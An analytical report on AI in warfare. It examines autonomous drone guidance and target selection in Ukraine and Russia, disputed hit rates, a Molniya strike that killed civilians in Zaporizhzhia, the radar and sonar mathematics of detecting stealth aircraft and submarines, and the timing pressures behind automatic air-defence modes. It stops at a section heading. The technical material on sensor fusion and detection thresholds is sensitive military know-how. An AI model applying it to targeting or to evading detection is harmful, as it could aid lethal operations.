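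Tracking software can follow an object without identifying it. CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, follows contrast and movement without classifying its target. It could follow a tractor if the operator mistakenly selected one instead of a tank.

The AI Incident Database reproduces an account of such an attack on a warehouse in Borysivka in 2025. An American-designed quadcopter called Bumblebee lost contact with its Ukrainian crew as it dived, but kept adjusting its course and hit the outside wall. Human-piloted drones had missed the same building. It is unclear whether the explosion harmed any soldiers.

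Target recognition requires a classifier trained on images of objects such as trucks and people. The classifier may only help the operator search for targets. Forsal.pl's *Kijów demoluje logistykę Rosjan. To sprawka "Hornetów"* (2026) describes footage in which the software on Ukraine's Hornet drone marks possible targets in green and the one the operator decides to attack in red. The drone then steers itself to the target. Software can also use the same classifier to launch an attack on an object it has recognised, without waiting for an operator, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon system.

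### What each side uses

| Function | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Visual navigation | In use, especially on long-range drones | In use on several types |
| Tracking a target a person chose | Widespread by 2026 | Standard on mass-produced Molniya drones |
| Choosing the target by software | Reported tests | Repeated combat trials, with signs of wider use in late 2026 |
| Coordinated swarms | Small experiments | Claimed, with some supporting observations |

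The best evidence of Russian drones choosing targets comes from wreckage of the V2U, a small attack drone. Those that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had a mobile-network modem. CSIS reports that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so no operator could have chosen the target during the flight or stopped the attack. These drones also carried a powerful computer and recognition software, and observers saw them search for targets, which suggests that software chose the targets. The missing link alone would not prove this, because a drone without one can also fly to fixed coordinates.

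Observers have also seen six or seven V2Us fly in formation and regroup after losses. CSIS infers that the drones may recognise one another by markings on their wings.

Some Russian claims are weaker. Reports credited the Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones after a software upgrade. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that a person was probably steering the Lancet until the end.

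The most specific report of Ukraine using software to choose targets concerns a single test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a manufacturer said that ten quadcopters were sent towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. *Line Crossed?* adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Fedorov has since said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. These accounts come from a manufacturer and a politician, and neither includes the number of such attacks that failed.

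### Hit rates

The estimates Reuters reported in 2024 still circulate, but they describe an earlier stage of the war. The later figures come from CSIS's interviews and a Bumblebee sales pamphlet described by DroneXL (2026).

| Date | Source | Pilot steers to the end | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Figures given to Reuters | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | 80%, a prediction |
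| March 2025 | Interviews by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | About 70–80% |
| January 2026 | Sales pamphlet, reported by DroneXL | No figure | Over 70%, the manufacturer's claim |

CSIS says that several interviewees from military organisations and companies agreed on the 70 to 80 percent figure. Their agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because they could all have been repeating the same estimate, and some of the companies sell the equipment. CSIS also says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent would be a 3.5- to 8-fold increase. Based on the same figures, the increase for highly skilled pilots would be only 1.4- to 2.7-fold.

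A Ukrainian manufacturer gave a much less favourable account two months later. After nearly two years of testing, it called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The manufacturer said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, while CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Different cameras and drones may explain part of the gap, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile without test data.

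A hit rate also depends on which flights count as attempts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, its pilots bring 60 close enough to lock on to a target, and 48 of those hit. The unit can report a hit rate of 80 percent per lock or 48 percent per launch. A commander needs the per-launch rate to decide how many drones to buy, but a company selling guidance software has a reason to prefer the higher per-lock rate.

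### How many drones a hit requires

If every drone has the same chance of hitting and the attempts are independent, the average number needed is:

drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

An average can mislead a commander who needs to stop a particular vehicle, since half a dozen drones may miss in a row. The last column of the table therefore gives the number of drones needed for at least a 90 percent chance of one hit.

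| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

CSIS reports that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine before. These numbers fit the interviewees' hit rates, since eight or nine drones per hit implies a rate of about 12 percent. They are probably the same estimate restated, so they add little independent support.

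The calculation omits several complications. Failures are rarely independent, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next one on the same frequency. A hit may damage a tank without disabling it. CSIS's interviewees spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone usually strikes the vehicle but may miss its weak point. A hit on a decoy or a civilian van also counts as a success if the person keeping the tally records it as one.

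Still, guidance can be worth buying even if the claimed hit rates are overstated. The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100. If an ordinary drone costs $500, a $100 module raises the price by a fifth, so it lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises by more than a fifth. For a novice who hits 10 percent of the time, that means a rate above 12 percent.

### What changed after June 2025

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Guidance remained unreliable, and Ukraine lacked money, computing power and specialists. Thirteen months later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that AI targeting had reached short-range FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and, in 2026, fixed-wing drones that attack supply lines.

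Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute reserved "AI" for systems that can identify and select targets independently, and called target tracking machine vision. Axe's "A.I. drones" include those that only steer themselves to a target. But the institute had also found little large-scale use of machine vision, and that later changed. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's production. According to media reports cited by 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026), Ukraine launched more than 10,000 drones of a single model, the Hornet, in the three months to early September 2026, or roughly 110 a day.

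The growth came where the technology already worked best. The developer who called machine vision "raw" had also said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances. Quadcopters struggled even to get within range of a target. Trucks on a supply road are also easier to pick out than a camouflaged gun near the front. Developers also had more training data by then. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes says in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

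Software is only part of the reason for the Hornet's success. The drone also uses the Starlink satellite network, which is harder to jam than an ordinary radio link, and it sends clear video until just before impact, Forsal.pl reports. The same article cites the Institute for the Study of War's count of Ukrainian mid-range strikes, which rose from 41 in January 2026 to 61 in February and 115 in March. Better guidance, a better link and a larger supply of drones could each have contributed to the increase.

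Accounts of who chooses the Hornet's targets also differ. Brown says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. The footage described by Forsal.pl shows an operator choosing the target. It is better evidence of how one unit used the drone in April, but it does not rule out that AI can also make the choice.

The advantage may already be shrinking. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites a Ukrainian officer who said in late 2026 that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kg could no longer disrupt logistics. The Hornet falls within that weight range because its warhead weighs 5 kg.

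The bigger change on the Russian side was that software began choosing targets for a mass-produced drone. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War had already cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, apparently V2Us, that needed no operator's approval to strike. That is a lot for a trial, but the figure appears to come from one Ukrainian expert. Russia began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Molniya was already in much wider use, with about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones in this attack did so.

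### Fibre-optic drones and the shortage of pilots

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and commands between the drone and its pilot, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt the signal. The pilot can watch the target until impact, or steer the drone away after noticing that a tank is inflatable. The cable prevents jamming from cutting the link without giving software any part in the decision to attack.

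Russia gained an advantage with these drones from mid-2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. They were simple enough to produce in quantity and precise enough to hit armoured vehicles, while machine vision was still failing in the field. In mid-2025 Ukraine was trying to catch up with Russian production. But the cable adds weight, which reduces how much explosive a drone can carry and how long it can fly, and its length limits the drone's range. It can also snag or break. A small drone could not realistically carry enough cable for a strike 100 km away.

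Fibre-optic drones also need a trained pilot throughout the flight, which is a serious drawback for Ukraine because its army is much smaller than Russia's. CSIS found that Ukrainian officials want autonomous systems mainly to remove soldiers from direct combat and conserve a limited force. Pilots have also become prime targets. Flying an FPV by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Terminal guidance takes over only for the last few seconds of each flight, but those are the hardest to fly, so less experienced pilots can carry out attacks.

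If a drone that cannot use a cable loses its radio link during an attack, tracking software is enough to deal with the loss. Even without jamming, armies would want software that can choose targets, because drones would then need fewer pilots and could hunt for targets that nobody has seen yet.

### Wrong targets and missing data

A tracking system can lose the target and lock on to something else. The Institute for the Study of War reports that footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If the link has failed by then, the pilot cannot correct the mistake.

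Decoys can cause a different error, in which the drone hits the object that the pilot or classifier selected, but the object is fake. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery. According to CSIS, AI can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but engineers must keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods.

Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times) that on 6 July 2026 Russian operators sent a Molniya drone to a petrol station they had chosen in Zaporizhzhia, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Because of software mistakes, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

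Investigators found an Nvidia computer but no antennas in the wreckage. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so investigators could examine the stored terrain images and the code that listed the types of target. This is unusually strong evidence of how the drone worked, though it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. People had directed the drone at a petrol station in a city, but its software failed to guide it there. If the drone had worked perfectly, it might have set off the propane tanks and killed more people.

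Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. In an earlier case, in May 2025, seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked, according to CSIS. Outside observers who see such a change of course cannot tell what the software classified as a target. Zaporizhzhia's defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

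UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the BBC that automatic target recognition was still making a significant number of errors at the end of the year. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), an article in Russian state media, quotes the head of a Russian drone company who alleges that Hornets target civilian buses. The speaker mainly argues that a bus could be hit and does not document a particular attack.

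Surrendering soldiers are a harder problem than vehicles. The laws of war forbid attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, but a classifier trained only to recognise people can't distinguish a soldier with raised hands from one who is still fighting. A tracker has even less information, because it follows the same shape before and after the soldier drops a rifle. A pilot connected by fibre or a working radio can break off the attack when a soldier surrenders, but nobody can stop a drone that has no link.

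The published hit rates don't show how often this happens, or how many hits were on civilians, decoys or friendly troops. Armies and manufacturers choose which videos and tests to publicize. An independent estimate would need a record of every launch in a given period, including the drones that disappeared, and someone to check what each one hit. Wreckage allows a partial check, but only of drones that came down within investigators' reach and left enough intact to study.

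## Finding stealth aircraft and quiet submarines

Stealth makes an aircraft harder to detect from far away, but the aircraft still reflects some radar energy and gives off heat. A submarine likewise makes some noise, however well engineers insulate its machinery. Software can help a defender pick these faint signals out of the background. In published experiments, machine learning improves detection somewhat, mostly in tests on sea echoes, and only when the sensor has received enough of the signal to work with. These results don't support some writers' conclusion that AI will soon leave nothing hidden.

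### The F-117 over Serbia

On 27 March 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Yugoslav missile battery shot down an American F-117 near Belgrade. It was the first combat loss of a stealth aircraft. The battery used the SA-3, a missile system that dates from 1961 according to the US Air Force Materiel Command, and the crew had no help from AI.

bmanalysis (2024), in *shooting down the stealth fighter*, reconstructs the engagement from the Serbian side. The battery's P-18 search radar, an old Soviet design that nobody had modified, showed three blips 23 km away. When one of them had closed to about 14 km, the commander switched on the fire control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to guide a missile. The crew twice failed to centre the target and switched the radar off, because a NATO anti-radar missile could reach them within 27 seconds. On the third attempt, two sergeants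 tracked the aircraft by turning wheels by hand. At about 13 km the battery fired two missiles, and one of them hit.

bmanalysis says the whole operation lasted about 23 seconds, but that can't include everything in the account. The first search with the fire control radar took ten seconds and the last took five or six, and the missile then flew for about 15. The search radar also gave some warning before that. An aircraft flying straight towards the radar at 250 metres per second takes 40 seconds to get from 23 km to 13 km.

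American accounts differ on how the crew guided the missile. Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, cites press reports that Air Force investigators thought the SA-3 was not operating in its normal radar-guided mode. The question remains unsettled because the Air Force had not publicly explained the loss when he wrote, and bmanalysis is openly partisan.

Lambeth also lists mistakes that reportedly made the aircraft easier to find. F-117s had flown much the same routes four nights in a row. American bombs had missed three low-frequency radars, and commanders had recalled the fighters that hunted active radars. The supporting jammer was 80 to 100 miles away and badly aligned. Experts at Lockheed Martin, which built the F-117, said even a standard turn could increase the aircraft's radar cross-section a hundredfold or more. By the fourth-root rule, a hundredfold increase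 would roughly triple the detection range.

In the Serbian account, the P-18 radar detected the F-117 only at 23 km, but detected other NATO aircraft at much greater distances. Stealth had shortened the range at which the radar could detect the F-117 without making it invisible. The loss of the F-117 was also unusual, since Serbian missiles brought down only two aircraft in the whole campaign, according to RAND's summary of Lambeth's article.

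### Other ways to find a stealth aircraft

Tracking an aircraft takes more accuracy than detecting it, and guiding a missile to it takes more still, because the missile has to get close enough for its warhead or its own sensor to work. Many claims about defeating stealth refer only to detection.

Low-frequency radar uses wavelengths of about a metre or more. Stealth shaping reflects radar waves away from the radar, but only if the aircraft's surfaces are much larger than the wavelength. A two-metre wave is about as long as a tail fin or wingtip, so these parts scatter it in many directions. Thin absorbent coatings also work less well at long wavelengths.

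Low-frequency radar has poor precision because the angular width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A two-metre wave from a ten-metre antenna makes a beam about 10 km wide at a distance of 50 km. A three-centimetre wave from a one-metre antenna makes a beam only 1.5 km wide at the same distance. A radar can estimate a position more finely than its beam width, but the wider beam still puts low-frequency radar at a large disadvantage.

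A defender can also put radar transmitters and receivers in different places. A stealth aircraft's shape reflects much of the radar energy away from the transmitter, and a receiver off to one side may pick some of it up. The signal's travel time gives only the total distance from transmitter to aircraft to receiver, and many positions share the same total. The defender therefore needs several receivers with closely matched clocks to work out where the aircraft is.

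Passive radar uses transmitters that already exist for other purposes. *Target Detection in Two-Channel Passive Radars with Inter-Receiver Collaboration* (2025) lists digital radio, television and mobile networks among them. One channel of the receiver records the broadcast directly while another picks up echoes, and software looks for delayed copies of the broadcast. Since the receiver transmits nothing, an anti-radar missile can't home in on it. *Metasurfaces Enable Active-Like Passive Radar* (2025) also credits these systems with resistance to jamming, but says they have difficulty extracting the weak echoes of small, slow drones. A stealth aircraft's speed helps separate its echo from ground echoes, but the echo is still weak. The defender also depends on the transmitters staying on the air.

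Infrared sensors detect heat from an aircraft's engines and from skin warmed by friction with the air. Designers can shield and cool the exhaust, but they can't remove all the heat. Cloud and moist air absorb infrared, and a single passive sensor measures direction but not distance. At short range, however, infrared is precise enough to guide a missile, and shoulder-fired missiles have used it for decades.

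| Method | Detecting | Tracking | Guiding a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency radar | Often possible | Coarse | Usually too imprecise alone |
| Separated transmitters and receivers | Depends on where the echo goes | Needs several receivers | Possible with very precise timing |
| Passive radar | Depends on nearby broadcasts | Needs several receivers or transmitters | Usually too imprecise alone |
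| Infrared | Short range, clear air | Good direction, poor distance | Good at short range |

Fusion combines several of these methods. A low-frequency radar might give a rough location, an infrared camera might find the aircraft within that area, and a fire control radar might then switch on for a few seconds. This works only if the sensors can share their data in time. On the night of the F-117 loss, according to bmanalysis, a Serbian listening unit identified at least five of the aircraft 44 minutes before the shootdown, but nobody told the missile battalions.

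### The cost of a lower threshold

All of these sensors also pick up noise. A radar divides the sky into cells by direction and distance, measures the power in each, and reports a detection when the power exceeds a threshold. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) defines the detection probability as the share of real targets that the detector reports, and the false alarm probability as the share of empty cells that it reports as targets. Lowering the threshold raises both probabilities.

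In ordinary receiver noise, the power in an empty cell follows an exponential distribution. If T is the threshold, in multiples of the average noise power, then:

false alarm probability = exp(−T)

The table applies this to a radar with a million cells per scan. The last column gives the range at which the same aircraft's average echo reaches the threshold, relative to the range in the first row.

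| Threshold T | False alarm probability | False alarms per scan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 |
| 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.19 |
| 3.45 | 1 in 31 | About 32,000 | 1.41 |
| 0.0138 | 98.6% | About 986,000 | 5.6 |

Halving the threshold from 13.8 to 6.9 extends the range by only 19 percent but raises false alarms from one per scan to a thousand. Lowering it a thousandfold to offset a thousandfold cut in radar cross-section would make the radar report a target in almost every empty cell.

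Because noise varies from place to place, many radars use constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which sets the threshold for each cell from the average power in neighbouring cells. For example, the standard detector in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) averages 20 neighbouring cells and is set to allow a false alarm in one out of 1,000 empty cells.

Fusion can let a radar use a lower threshold without raising the expected number of false alarms. If another sensor narrows the search from a million cells to a thousand, the radar can use a threshold of 6.9 in those cells and still expect only one false alarm.

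### Combining scans

Noise appears in random cells from one scan to the next, while an aircraft follows a path. Suppose the lower threshold gives 1,000 false alarms per scan. If aircraft stood still, the software could require two alarms in a row from the same cell. An empty cell has a one-in-a-million chance of producing both, so the expected number of false alarms per scan would fall back to one.

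Because aircraft move, the software has to check several cells that an aircraft could have reached by the next scan. If there are ten cells to check, about ten of the 1,000 false alarms will have a matching false alarm in the second scan, and on average only 0.1 will have another in the third. Requiring detections in three scans in a row therefore removes more false alarms than the lower threshold added, but it misses any aircraft that doesn't show up in all three.

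A faint aircraft's echo may not cross the detection threshold in any single scan. In a method called track-before-detect, software adds up the power along each possible path over several scans before deciding whether anything is there. With eight scans added together, the average power per scan needs to exceed only 3.6 times the noise, instead of 13.8 times for a single scan, for the same one-in-a-million false alarm probability. If the echo fluctuates independently between scans, the radar can then detect an aircraft with about a seventh of the cross-section with the same 50 percent probability, or detect the same aircraft at about 60 percent longer range.

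For the stealthy aircraft in the first section's example, that would mean a detection range of about 85 km instead of 53, still far short of the 300 km for an ordinary aircraft. Even 85 km is optimistic, because each additional path the software tests is another chance for a false alarm. Combining scans also takes time. If each scan takes ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 21 km between the first scan and the eighth, which is much of the added range.

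Some echoes are too weak for any software to find. At the distance where a radar with a threshold of 13.8 has a 50 percent chance of detecting an ordinary aircraft in one scan, the aircraft's average echo is about 19 times as strong as the noise. A stealthy aircraft with a thousandth of the cross-section returns an echo only about 2 percent as strong as the noise. If the radar is set to allow a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty cells, it will report the stealthy aircraft in about 1.1 of every 1,000 scans.

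For a single power measurement in this kind of noise, a simple threshold is mathematically the best test, so a neural network given only that measurement can't beat it. Adding scans would eventually reveal the aircraft, but it would take about 63,000, or a week at ten seconds each. To do better, the defender has to collect more information with a larger antenna or another sensor.

### Where learning helps

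Learning from data is most useful when the noise doesn't follow the textbook distribution. Waves on the sea produce unwanted echoes, called clutter, with occasional strong spikes that look like targets. Xu, Tang and Bai (2026), in *Data-Driven Likelihood-Ratio Construction for Radar Detection via Bernstein Induction Operators*, developed a method that learns clutter statistics from recordings without targets. In simulated, exponentially distributed clutter, adding up the power of eight scans came close to the best possible result. In spikier clutter, adding up the power did worse, and their method nearly matched the best possible detector.

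They then added artificial echoes to recordings of real sea clutter. When the echo had a quarter of the clutter's power, their method detected 18.0 percent of targets, compared with 16.7 and 13.0 percent for detectors based on two standard clutter models. The improvement is useful, but the method still missed 82 percent of the targets.

In *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to read radar signals. They tested it on nine recordings of small objects on the sea surface, taken by a radar on Canada's east coast in 1993. It detected 72.06 percent of the target samples, compared with 66.18 percent for the best earlier network. But the researchers trained it on the first tenth of each recording and tested it on later parts of the same recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how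 it would perform in a different sea or on a different target. They also set the alarm threshold using the test data, which a radar crew could not do in advance.

Both experiments allowed far more false alarms than an air defence radar with a million cells could tolerate. Hu and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 0.2 percent and Xu and colleagues at 0.5 percent. At those rates, the radar would raise 2,000 or 5,000 false alarms each time it checked all its cells.

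Other recent results are also encouraging but limited. In *Radar Intelligent Detection with Coarse-Grained Labels* (2026), a learned detector beat four standard CFAR methods in sea clutter, but the echoes ranged from as strong as the clutter to about 12 times stronger. Stealth is meant to keep echoes much weaker. *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection* (2026) describes a network that was trained on simulated clutter and worked on real sea clutter without retraining. That is a harder test than reusing one recording, although the targets were artificial and the false alarm rate was 1 percent.

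Better statistical methods can help even without a neural network. In the radar simulations in *Sparse Signal Reconstruction for Track-Before-Detect* (2025), sparse Bayesian learning detected 92.5 percent of objects with a false alarm rate of 0.046, while matching pursuit detected 76.3 percent with a false alarm rate of 0.502.

All of these experiments used artificial echoes or objects at sea, not stealth aircraft. Training a detector for stealth aircraft would be harder because their owners try to keep opponents from recording them, as they do with wartime radar modes. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) illustrates the danger of gaps in training data with an invented case. A company trains a drone detector only on fixed-wing drones, and the detector passes its tests but then misses drones with rotors at a public event.

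### Public claims and the F-35 over Iran

Chinese manufacturers market low-frequency radars as able to detect stealth aircraft. This is plausible, since an old Soviet radar did so in 1999. But the claim means little without the range, the angle from which the radar detected the aircraft, the false alarm rate and the accuracy of the track. Peacetime detections are especially weak evidence, because American stealth fighters often carry reflectors that enlarge their radar cross-section, so a radar that tracks one near a border may mostly be tracking the reflector.

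The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested stealth aircraft in combat. In March, an F-35 made an emergency landing after a mission over Iran. US Central Command confirmed the landing but not the cause, while anonymous sources told CNN that enemy fire had hit the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *US F-35 makes emergency landing after reportedly taking hostile fire over Iran*. The command's spokesman said the pilot was in stable condition (Stephen N R, 2026, *US F-35 hit during Iran mission, makes emergency landing*).

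In September, a US inspector general's report attributed an F-35's damage to "enemy fire" without naming Iran, according to 林 (2026), in *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged. The only stealth fighter or bomber on the list is one F-35A damaged by Iranian ground fire, an entry based on a news article from March.

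Some public claims go further than this evidence. A Chinese military column called the incident the first combat shootdown of a fifth-generation fighter, according to Newtalk's *史上頭一次五代機被擊落?* (2026). The column cited a Congressional Budget Office table of equipment losses that includes an F-35. But the aircraft landed, and an air force may have to replace a jet that was damaged but not shot down.

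Iranian state media also overstated the official findings. PressTV's *Pentagon finally admits Iran struck US F-35 fighter jet* (2026) treats the inspector general's report as an admission that Iran hit the jet, although the report did not name Iran. In PressTV's *‘Live with it’* (2026), the speaker of Iran's parliament says the era of F-35s being "hunted down" has begun. One damaged F-35 in about seven months is weak evidence for that. A fair estimate of the risk would also require knowing how many flights F-35s made and how many Iranian missiles missed.

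There is less evidence about how Iran found the F-35. Newtalk reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that appeared to show a camera tracking the jet, a missile approaching and the jet trailing smoke. The Plunge Daily's *US F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Iran Mission* (2026) cites unnamed experts who say infrared tracking may be a new challenge for stealth aircraft. If the video is genuine, it suggests Iran could track the jet optically near the end of the engagement. It doesn't show which sensor detected the jet first, or whether AI played any part.

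The Yeshiva World's *Incident That Alarmed The Pentagon* (2026), citing Axios, reports that an Iranian battery fired a missile at an F-35 protecting tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. If the story is accurate, the battery had at least a rough idea of where the aircraft was. But the launch doesn't prove that the battery was tracking it well, and the Congressional Research Service lists only the one F-35.

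The same list includes at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, drones without comparable stealth. That contrast is consistent with stealth still offering protection, but the comparison is not fair because Reapers are slow and circle for hours, and commanders can send them on missions they would consider too dangerous for a pilot.

### Listening for submarines

Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, so navies mainly use sound to find submarines. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the ship that sent it. Passive sonar listens for noise from the submarine's machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull. Engineers reduce this noise by mounting machinery on flexible supports and reshaping propellers, and they cover hulls with tiles that absorb sonar pulses.

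For passive sonar, the sound makes only a one-way trip, so if it spreads equally in all directions it weakens with the square of the distance, as jamming does:

passive detection range ∝ (noise power)^½

Cutting a submarine's noise power to a thousandth divides the range at which it can be heard by about 32. An underwater microphone that could hear the original submarine from 100 km away would have to be within about 3 km of the quieter one. Real ranges vary widely because layers of warm and cold water bend sound and can trap or block it.

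Some analysts predict that AI and large numbers of cheap sensors will make submarines detectable anywhere in the oceans. They expect underwater drones to carry microphones closer to submarines, satellites to search for wakes, and software to combine clues that a sonar operator would miss.

AI could plausibly make quiet submarines easier to find. A submarine's machinery often produces steady tones, and software can add up the energy in a tone over many minutes, much as a radar adds up scans. A trained classifier could also sort possible submarines from cargo ships and whales across thousands of microphones, far more than people could listen to.

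The size of the ocean is a major obstacle to finding quiet submarines. Suppose a submarine may be anywhere in a patrol area of a million square kilometres. If each sensor can hear it from 100 km, about 32 sensors are enough to cover the area, before allowing for overlap. If each can hear it from only about 3 km, the navy needs about 32,000. Each sensor needs power and has to survive storms, fishing nets and enemy interference. It also has to report what it hears, which means surfacing, using a cable or sending slow messages by sound.

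False alarms add up as well. If each of the 32,000 sensors makes one decision a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, the network will raise about 46 false alarms a day. A ship, aircraft or drone would have to check each one unless other sensors could rule it out.

Other signals fade even faster than sound. A steel submarine disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A magnetic sensor that is a thousand times more sensitive therefore works at only ten times the range, and natural variations in the field may reduce that range further. Seawater weakens laser light even more. If it absorbs half of the light every 15 metres, a pulse that travels to a submarine 150 metres down and back keeps only about a millionth of its energy, before any losses from reflection. Satellites searching for a submarine's wake have to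 distinguish it from waves caused by wind and other ships.

A navy may have few recordings of an opponent's newest submarines. A crew can change the submarine's sound by changing speed, and decoys can imitate it. AI may still make antisubmarine forces considerably better at finding submarines in narrow straits or near ports, where they can place sensors close together and know roughly where a submarine must pass, but the open ocean is much harder to search.

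Navies keep their best measurements secret, so outsiders can't directly test the prediction that submarines will become easy to find. The United States and Britain are still building missile submarines that they plan to operate for decades, which suggests that they don't expect this to happen soon. Both governments could be wrong, and long shipbuilding programmes are hard to cancel, but they have data that outside analysts lack.

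### Missile submarines and nuclear retaliation

An attacker can target missile silos and airfields because their locations are known. A missile submarine on patrol is supposed to survive such an attack and retaliate, which gives the attacker a reason not to strike. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and normally keeps at least one on patrol.

To prevent retaliation from the sea, an attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol and destroy them all at nearly the same time. A single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Suppose the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each submarine, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of success is then 90 percent against a country with one submarine at sea, but only 35 percent against a country with ten. Better detection would therefore threaten small fleets long before large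 ones. But the attempts may not be independent, because a new sensor that works against one submarine would probably work against others of the same class.

Detecting a submarine once is also much easier than keeping track of it. If it moves at 10 km/h, a day later it could be anywhere within 240 km of where the sensor lost contact, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. The attacker would have to follow each submarine continuously, or find them all again just before striking.

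Fear of detection can change how a government acts even if submarines remain hard to find. A government that thinks an opponent can find its submarines might keep them in defended waters near home or build more of them. It might also plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the attack could destroy them. Its leaders could then not wait to find out whether an alarm was false.

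## Air defence mistakes from 1988 to 2026

Since about 1980, some air defence systems have been able to fire without a person approving each shot, because some missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to deliberate. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread correct radar data and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had mistaken for missiles. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15Es, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part.

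### Why automatic modes exist

An anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar. With heights in metres and the result in kilometres, the radar can see a target out to about:

radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

The formula allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, it gives a horizon distance of about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds, and one travelling at 1,000 metres per second does so in under 30. A more sensitive radar wouldn't detect the missile any sooner, because the missile is behind the horizon until then.

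The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the ship has to destroy the faster missile at least 2 km away, its interceptor also averages 1,000 metres per second, and the radar needs 8 seconds to confirm the track. The crew then has 16 seconds to approve a launch. Leaving time for a second shot if the first misses, including 2 seconds to see the result, reduces this to 8 seconds. A person can press a button in that time but can hardly check what the track is, especially if several missiles arrive together. Against the slower missile, the same assumptions leave about 77 seconds for a single shot, so the case for automatic firing is much weaker.

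Raising the radar gives a ship more time to respond. A radar aircraft at 9,000 m can detect the same missile from about 400 km away, which gives nearly seven minutes of warning even if the missile flies at 1,000 metres per second. But a navy has to keep such an aircraft in the air around the clock, and the ship may be unable to guide an interceptor to a target beyond its own horizon.

### From manual to automatic

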